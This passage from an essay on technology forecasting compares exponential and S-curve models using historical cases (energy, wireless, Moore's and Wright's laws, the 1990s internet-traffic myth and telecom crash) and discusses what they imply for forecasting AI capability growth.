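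Their evidence against S-curves in performance is weaker than their conclusion suggests. For energy, they compared the exponential only with a straight line, which fitted much worse. A logistic curve still far below its ceiling would have fitted about as well as the exponential. They also used only the best performance available at each date, so a device that had stopped improving dropped out of the trend as soon as a better one appeared. This is the right way to track a function, but it hides the plateaus of individual devices. For example, power transmission by alternating current showed signs of levelling off before high-voltage direct current continued the rise.

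The growth rates for energy technologies also varied widely. The energy a battery stores per kilogram grew by 2.8% a year from 1884 to 2005, doubling about every 25 years. Power transmission, measured by combining the amount of power with the distance it could be sent, grew by 0.7% a year with mechanical systems, such as belts and shafts, and by 13% a year with electricity.

One of the 14 measures in the two studies, the power an engine delivers per dollar, did seem to level off. It improved very little in the 60 years before 2005. Koh and Magee suggest that manufacturers were spending money on fuel efficiency, lower noise and cleaner exhaust, which the measure doesn't include. Engines may have kept improving overall, but buyers who wanted only cheap power would have seen a plateau.

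Progress in wireless transmission, by contrast, accelerated sharply. *The Progress in Wireless Data Transport* (Amaya and Magee, 2008) found that the speed of the best wireless systems doubled about every 13 years from 1895 to 1979 and about every 16 months after that. Amaya and Magee attribute the change to cellular networks, which divide an area into small cells so that many users can share the same frequencies. The data from the 84 years before the change were all close to one exponential, so a forecaster extrapolating from them would have missed it.

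Amaya and Magee extended the newer trend to 2015 and predicted speeds of about 10 gigabits per second, with 30 bits per second per hertz of radio spectrum. The fastest mainstream Wi-Fi standard of 2015 had a theoretical maximum of about 7 gigabits per second, and the LTE-Advanced standard for mobile phones had a design peak of 30 bits per second per hertz. The forecasts were therefore close, at least for peak performance under ideal conditions. Amaya and Magee declined to extend their third trend, the amount of data a network can deliver per square metre. Much of that growth came from making cells smaller, and they saw little use in cells smaller than a person.

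An S-curve fitted to early data would have badly underestimated Moore's law. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Magee (2008) reported fitting a logistic curve to Moore's original data on components per chip. The curve had a ceiling below 10,000, but the industry had since reached about a billion.

Magee disagrees with people who think Moore's prediction came true because chipmakers planned around it. He counts more than 40 long exponential trends, with rates from about 1% to 45% a year, and says that nobody predicted any of them except Moore's. The exponential growth in computing power had also begun decades before Moore wrote. Magee thinks Moore was lucky in his field, because chips had improved tenfold in three and a half years, while an engineer working on batteries or turbines would have needed a whole career, about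 40 years, to see as much change. The other trends are good evidence that exponential progress does not need a famous forecast, though the chip industry's shared plans may still have affected its pace.

Hilbert finds that better technology contributed two to six times as much as additional devices to the growth in the world's capacity to store and communicate information between 1986 and 2007. Even during one of the fastest adoption booms on record, as mobile phones and the internet spread around the world, a count of devices would have missed most of this growth.

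## What these histories can and cannot tell forecasters about AI

Magee compiled his exponential trends in hindsight. A forecaster at the time had only the early data and could not know whether the trend would bend the following year. To test how well such a forecaster could have done, researchers have made predictions from old data and compared them with later data.

### How well simple rules forecast costs

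In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested cost forecasts for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminium and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost. They fitted a formula to the data up to a given year, predicted the cost in every later year, and repeated this with other cutoff years.

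Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas from earlier research. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936. It holds that costs fall by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Adding parameters to an AI growth curve could likewise improve its fit to past data but make its forecasts worse.

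Wright's and Moore's laws did almost equally well because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost *c* falls at a rate *m* and cumulative production *x* grows at a rate *g*, then

$$c = c_0\,e^{-mt}, \quad x = x_0\,e^{gt} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}$$

When production doubles at a steady rate, a steady yearly fall in cost is also a steady fall per doubling of production. Solar panels became about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled roughly every three years, so each doubling cut the cost by about 26%. If production had started doubling only every six years, the yearly fall in cost would have halved under Wright's law but stayed the same under Moore's law.

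Nagy and colleagues had too few cases of this kind to tell which law would have been right. A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found Wright's law only slightly better, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. AI forecasters lack the same kind of evidence. Computing power and spending have grown exponentially alongside the models' abilities, so forecasters cannot tell from the past trend how much progress would slow if spending slowed.

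None of the six formulas has a ceiling, so the study did not test exponentials against S-curves. But if costs had often stopped falling without warning, forecasts based on Moore's law would have been poor.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts tend to miss. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. In their model, cost falls by its usual percentage each year plus or minus a random shock, and later years do not undo the shocks. Suppose that a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost, as a multiple of the estimated year-to-year variance, is

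$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, and *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated growth rate. The two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*, so when a forecast extends further ahead than the data reach back, error in the growth rate adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on six years of data. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large because good and bad years tended to come in runs. After they adjusted for this, the model matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this.

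Their forecast for solar panels is very uncertain even with 33 years of data. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their formula gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

Technologies that improved faster were less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by about 57% a year, but in a typical year it differed from that trend by a factor of 2.3. The cost of milk fell by 2% a year and typically differed from its trend by only 2%. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. If the pattern carries over to AI, forecasters should expect larger surprises in both directions than with solar panels. The comparison is loose, though, because these technologies' records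 measure cost, which METR's chart doesn't include.

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved as they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years they could test properly. This favours estimating AI's growth from the whole period since 2019, not just the faster years since 2024. But the trend since 2019 has clearly underestimated the models of 2026.

### Plateaus that came later than forecast

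*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reproduces two sets of official projections that repeatedly showed growth slowing too early. One set is from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Successive editions of its *World Energy Outlook* projected that the amount of solar power added each year would level off or fall slightly, but it kept growing.

Solar power keeps growing even when annual additions are level. If a country has 100 gigawatts of panels and adds 40 every year, it has 300 after five years. If the additions instead grow by 30% a year, it has about 570. A forecaster who expects level additions can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two within five years, even without predicting a ceiling.

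The IEA presents its projections as scenarios based on particular government policies, so scoring them as forecasts is a little unfair. Still, the repeated misses in one direction suggest the scenarios left something out. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, and more production makes panels cheaper, so demand can grow even if governments do nothing new.

The other set is United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN's method assumes that a falling birth rate eventually settles, as it has in countries where the decline began earlier. The projections show the fall slowing soon after the last data point, but the actual rates kept dropping. The UN may still have been right that the rates eventually settle. South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling in 2025, although Colombia's and Chile's were still declining.

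Sandberg and colleagues found the same error in S-curves fitted too early, which tend to put the bend near the present. Anyone forecasting that AI is levelling off this year therefore needs to justify the date as well as the ceiling.

### Internet traffic in the late 1990s

During the internet boom, executives and officials kept saying that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* traces the claim to a February 1997 press release from the telephone company WorldCom and an April 1998 report from the US Department of Commerce. The department used data that ended in 1996.

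Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T, estimated the real traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links. The table gives his figures from *Traffic Growth and Network Spending*. The last column shows what the traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1996.

| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | If doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
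| 1990 | 1 | |
| 1994 | 16 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 38 million |
| 2001 | 40,000–70,000 | 470 million |

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had been roughly true for a short time. From the end of 1994 to the end of 1996, as the World Wide Web spread, traffic rose about 90-fold, doubling every 3.7 months. Before and after that, it doubled about once a year. By the end of 2001, a forecast based on the 100-day figure would have been roughly 7,000 to 12,000 times too high.

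In December 1996, a forecaster of internet traffic had to choose between the long-run growth rate and a much faster recent one. Readers of METR's chart have faced a similar choice since 2024. The long-run rate turned out to be right for internet traffic. The faster growth had lasted two years, so Lindy's law would have given it even odds of lasting two more, but it ended almost immediately. For AI, the faster rate has so far been more accurate, and it has now lasted about as long as the period of faster internet growth did.

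People could have found the error at the time. In October 1998, Coffman and Odlyzko's *The size and growth rate of the Internet* put growth at about 100% a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that simple arithmetic could refute the claim. If traffic had doubled every three months for six years from the end of 1994, it would have grown almost 17 million-fold. Each of 500 million users would then have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day.

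The same kind of check does not refute METR's trend. Starting from 40 hours, five more years at the latest doubling time would give a horizon of about 2,000 working years. That is the labour of about 400 people over five years, a plausible size for a large software project. The forecast is more likely to fail because of its inputs. Computing power that grew fivefold each year would increase about 3,000-fold in five years, and there may not be enough money or chips for that.

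Part of the confusion arose because listeners mistook growth in one company's capacity for growth in total traffic. In a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) explained that two executives closely associated with the claim had mostly been talking about capacity, and only about WorldCom's subsidiary UUNET.

### The fibre that nobody used

Telecom companies borrowed heavily to build for the traffic they expected. In late 2000, the head of the network company Level 3 cited the supposed doubling of traffic every three or four months as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand. Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that between the ends of 1997 and 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre fivefold, and better equipment raised the capacity of each fibre 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose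 only about fourfold.

Demand grew much less than internet traffic because the internet was still a small part of the network. The next table starts from Odlyzko's figures for the end of 1997 and extends each growth rate for four years.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share in 1997 | Yearly growth | Size in 2001 (total in 1997 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines and other company data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
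| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Applying the internet forecast to the whole network would have been a mistake even if the forecast had been right. AI forecasters make the same mistake if they assume that AI is improving at all office work as fast as it is at checkable programming tasks.

The bust began in 2000. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that prices on long-distance networks fell much more than the new companies had expected, and that many of them could not pay the interest on their debts. According to one estimate in the Laser Focus World article, carriers had equipped only 10% of their fibres to carry traffic and were using only 10% of the channels on those fibres.

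Some of this spare capacity made sense. Digging the trench costs far more than the fibre, so companies lay extra strands for later. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* finds that companies entered the market to excess only by swapping and leasing each other's lines, not by physically building networks. The traffic myth was also not the only cause. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, argue that explaining the boom and bust also requires accounting for changes in technology and regulation.

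Investors had badly misjudged the internet, but its traffic kept growing very fast through the crash. One analyst estimated that American traffic doubled in 2001 and grew by 85% in 2002.

### Is AI like a communication network?

A forecaster who uses the telegraph, the telephone and the railways to argue that AI will plateau early has to assume that AI is similar enough to those networks, that the curves measure the same kind of thing, that people can estimate the ceiling, and that the chosen cases are typical.

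The similarity is strongest for data centres. Like railway and fibre companies, AI companies raise large sums to build ahead of demand, and they could build too much. But a crash in AI investment would probably hurt AI performance more than the telecom crash hurt internet traffic. Traffic could grow for years on the unused fibre already in the ground, with new equipment needed only at the ends, whereas AI chips become obsolete within a few years and each larger training run needs more of them.

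The models themselves are less like a network, because an AI company can offer a new model to all its customers on the same day, while a telephone company had to run a wire to each new home. If AI is more like computer hardware, history suggests decades of exponential improvement, but if it is more like aircraft, history suggests a plateau once further gains are no longer worth their cost. Forecasters can get almost any answer by choosing the comparison, so they need to justify that choice independently of the forecast it produces.

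A historical trend also has to measure the same kind of thing as the AI trend it is compared with. The S-curves of telephones and railways are a reasonable guide to how many people or companies will use AI. METR's chart shows performance, so the capacity of telephone cables is the better comparison for it.

The 1950 telephone forecast took its ceiling from the number of households, but railways had no such limit, and even curves fitted late in the American network's growth overshot its peak. Language models are harder still to forecast because nobody knows the greatest ability a model could have, and the level of a human expert isn't a natural stopping point. Chess programs, for example, passed the best human players and kept improving.

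### Which technologies people remember

A technology's S-curve is complete only after its growth has ended. A collection of complete S-curves therefore leaves out every technology that is still improving, so it cannot show how often fast growth ends soon. It also leaves out technologies that failed before anyone collected data on them.

Collections of exponential trends have the opposite bias. Farmer and Lafond, like Nagy and colleagues, used whatever data they could find, and people are more likely to keep records of technologies that succeed. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for lack of clear improvement. One was nuclear power, which a forecaster in 1960 would not have known to exclude. Its costs rose, and Farmer and Lafond note that experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

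They report that removing various technologies hardly changed their results. Their method is still a fair guide to a technology already known to be improving, as AI is. It is a weaker guide to how long improvement lasts, because a technology whose costs fell for a few years and then rose might have been left off their list.

Forecasts are also biased by selection, because technologies attract attention when they have just grown unusually fast. Such speed is often partly temporary, as it was for internet traffic in 1996. This is a reason to expect somewhat slower growth than the most recent rate, but not a halt.

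### Feedback and faster inputs

Profits from a telephone network could pay people to design its successor, and the Bell System's laboratories produced the transistor in 1947. AI can also do some of the research itself, which a telephone network could not. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, this has already sped up progress at one company, and the histories of the telegraph and the railways contain nothing comparable.

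AI's inputs have also grown much faster than those of most earlier technologies. The computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while solar panel production doubled about every three years. Fast growth in inputs allows fast progress, but it also brings limits closer. Suppose both could grow 1,000-fold before reaching a limit. At these rates, solar production would reach it in 30 years, and AI training would reach it in a little over four. A forecaster who assumed AI's growth would last as long as that of the railways, which took over 50 years to rise from 10% to 90%, could therefore be far too optimistic, even though the railways are usually an argument for caution.

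### Five questions to ask of any growth curve

Asking which features decided how the earlier cases turned out is more useful to a forecaster than settling which historical case AI resembles most. The table compares telephones in American homes in 1950 with language models in late 2026.

| Question | Household telephones, 1950 | Language models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the limit known? | Yes, every household | Unknown |
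| What fraction has the technology reached? | 62% | Unknown |
| Is the cost of each further gain rising? | Probably, for remote homes | Yes in computing power, uncertain in money |
| Is a successor working in the laboratory? | Yes, in an early form | Unknown to outsiders |
| Is there demand for more performance? | Yes | Yes |

Telephone adoption had reached 62% by 1950, which was past its inflection point, so a forecaster could expect growth to slow within a decade or so. No one can calculate the equivalent percentage for language models without knowing the ceiling on their ability. People sometimes use a benchmark score instead, but a model that answers 85% of a test's questions correctly has not necessarily reached 85% of possible ability.

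The homes still without a telephone in 1950 were often on farms, which needed longer wires. Long-distance calls were getting cheaper, so the cost of connecting another home could rise while the cost of using the network fell. In AI, each doubling of the time horizon seems to need several times as much effective compute as the last, but the pace of algorithmic progress is too uncertain for forecasters to tell how quickly the financial cost is rising.

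By 1950, a successor to the household telephone already existed in primitive form. The Bell System had started a telephone service for cars in St. Louis in 1946, and one of its engineers had described a cellular network in 1947. But the first commercial cellular network in the United States did not open until 1983. A forecaster who said in 1950 that a successor existed would have been right, but could not have known that the wait would be more than 30 years. Forecasters therefore also need to ask what the successor still lacks. Mobile telephones lacked radio spectrum, small electronics and cheap computing.

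AI companies keep much of their research secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a successor to today's reasoning models is already working. Even the companies may not know which of their experiments will matter. METR had unusual access to Anthropic and found no evidence of a major obstacle in the following 12 months. This suggests that Anthropic does not need a successor immediately, but it does not show that one exists.

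Demand for telephones was strong in 1950, when many homes were still waiting for a line or sharing one with neighbours. For language models, the rising price of renting AI chips suggests that customers want more computing power than suppliers can provide. The higher price is weaker evidence that customers would pay for more capable models, because they may be using the chips to run existing models more often. Better evidence would be how much extra they pay for the best model when a cheaper one can already do most of their work.

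The answers also depend on which curve the forecaster chooses. In 1950, telephone adoption was more than halfway to its ceiling, but undersea telephone cables had barely started, and the first one across the Atlantic was six years away. Engineers could not use a count of households to estimate how many calls a cable might one day carry. Similarly, the number of people using language models could level off while the models' ability continues to grow, or ability could level off while use keeps growing as companies learn to use the models they have.
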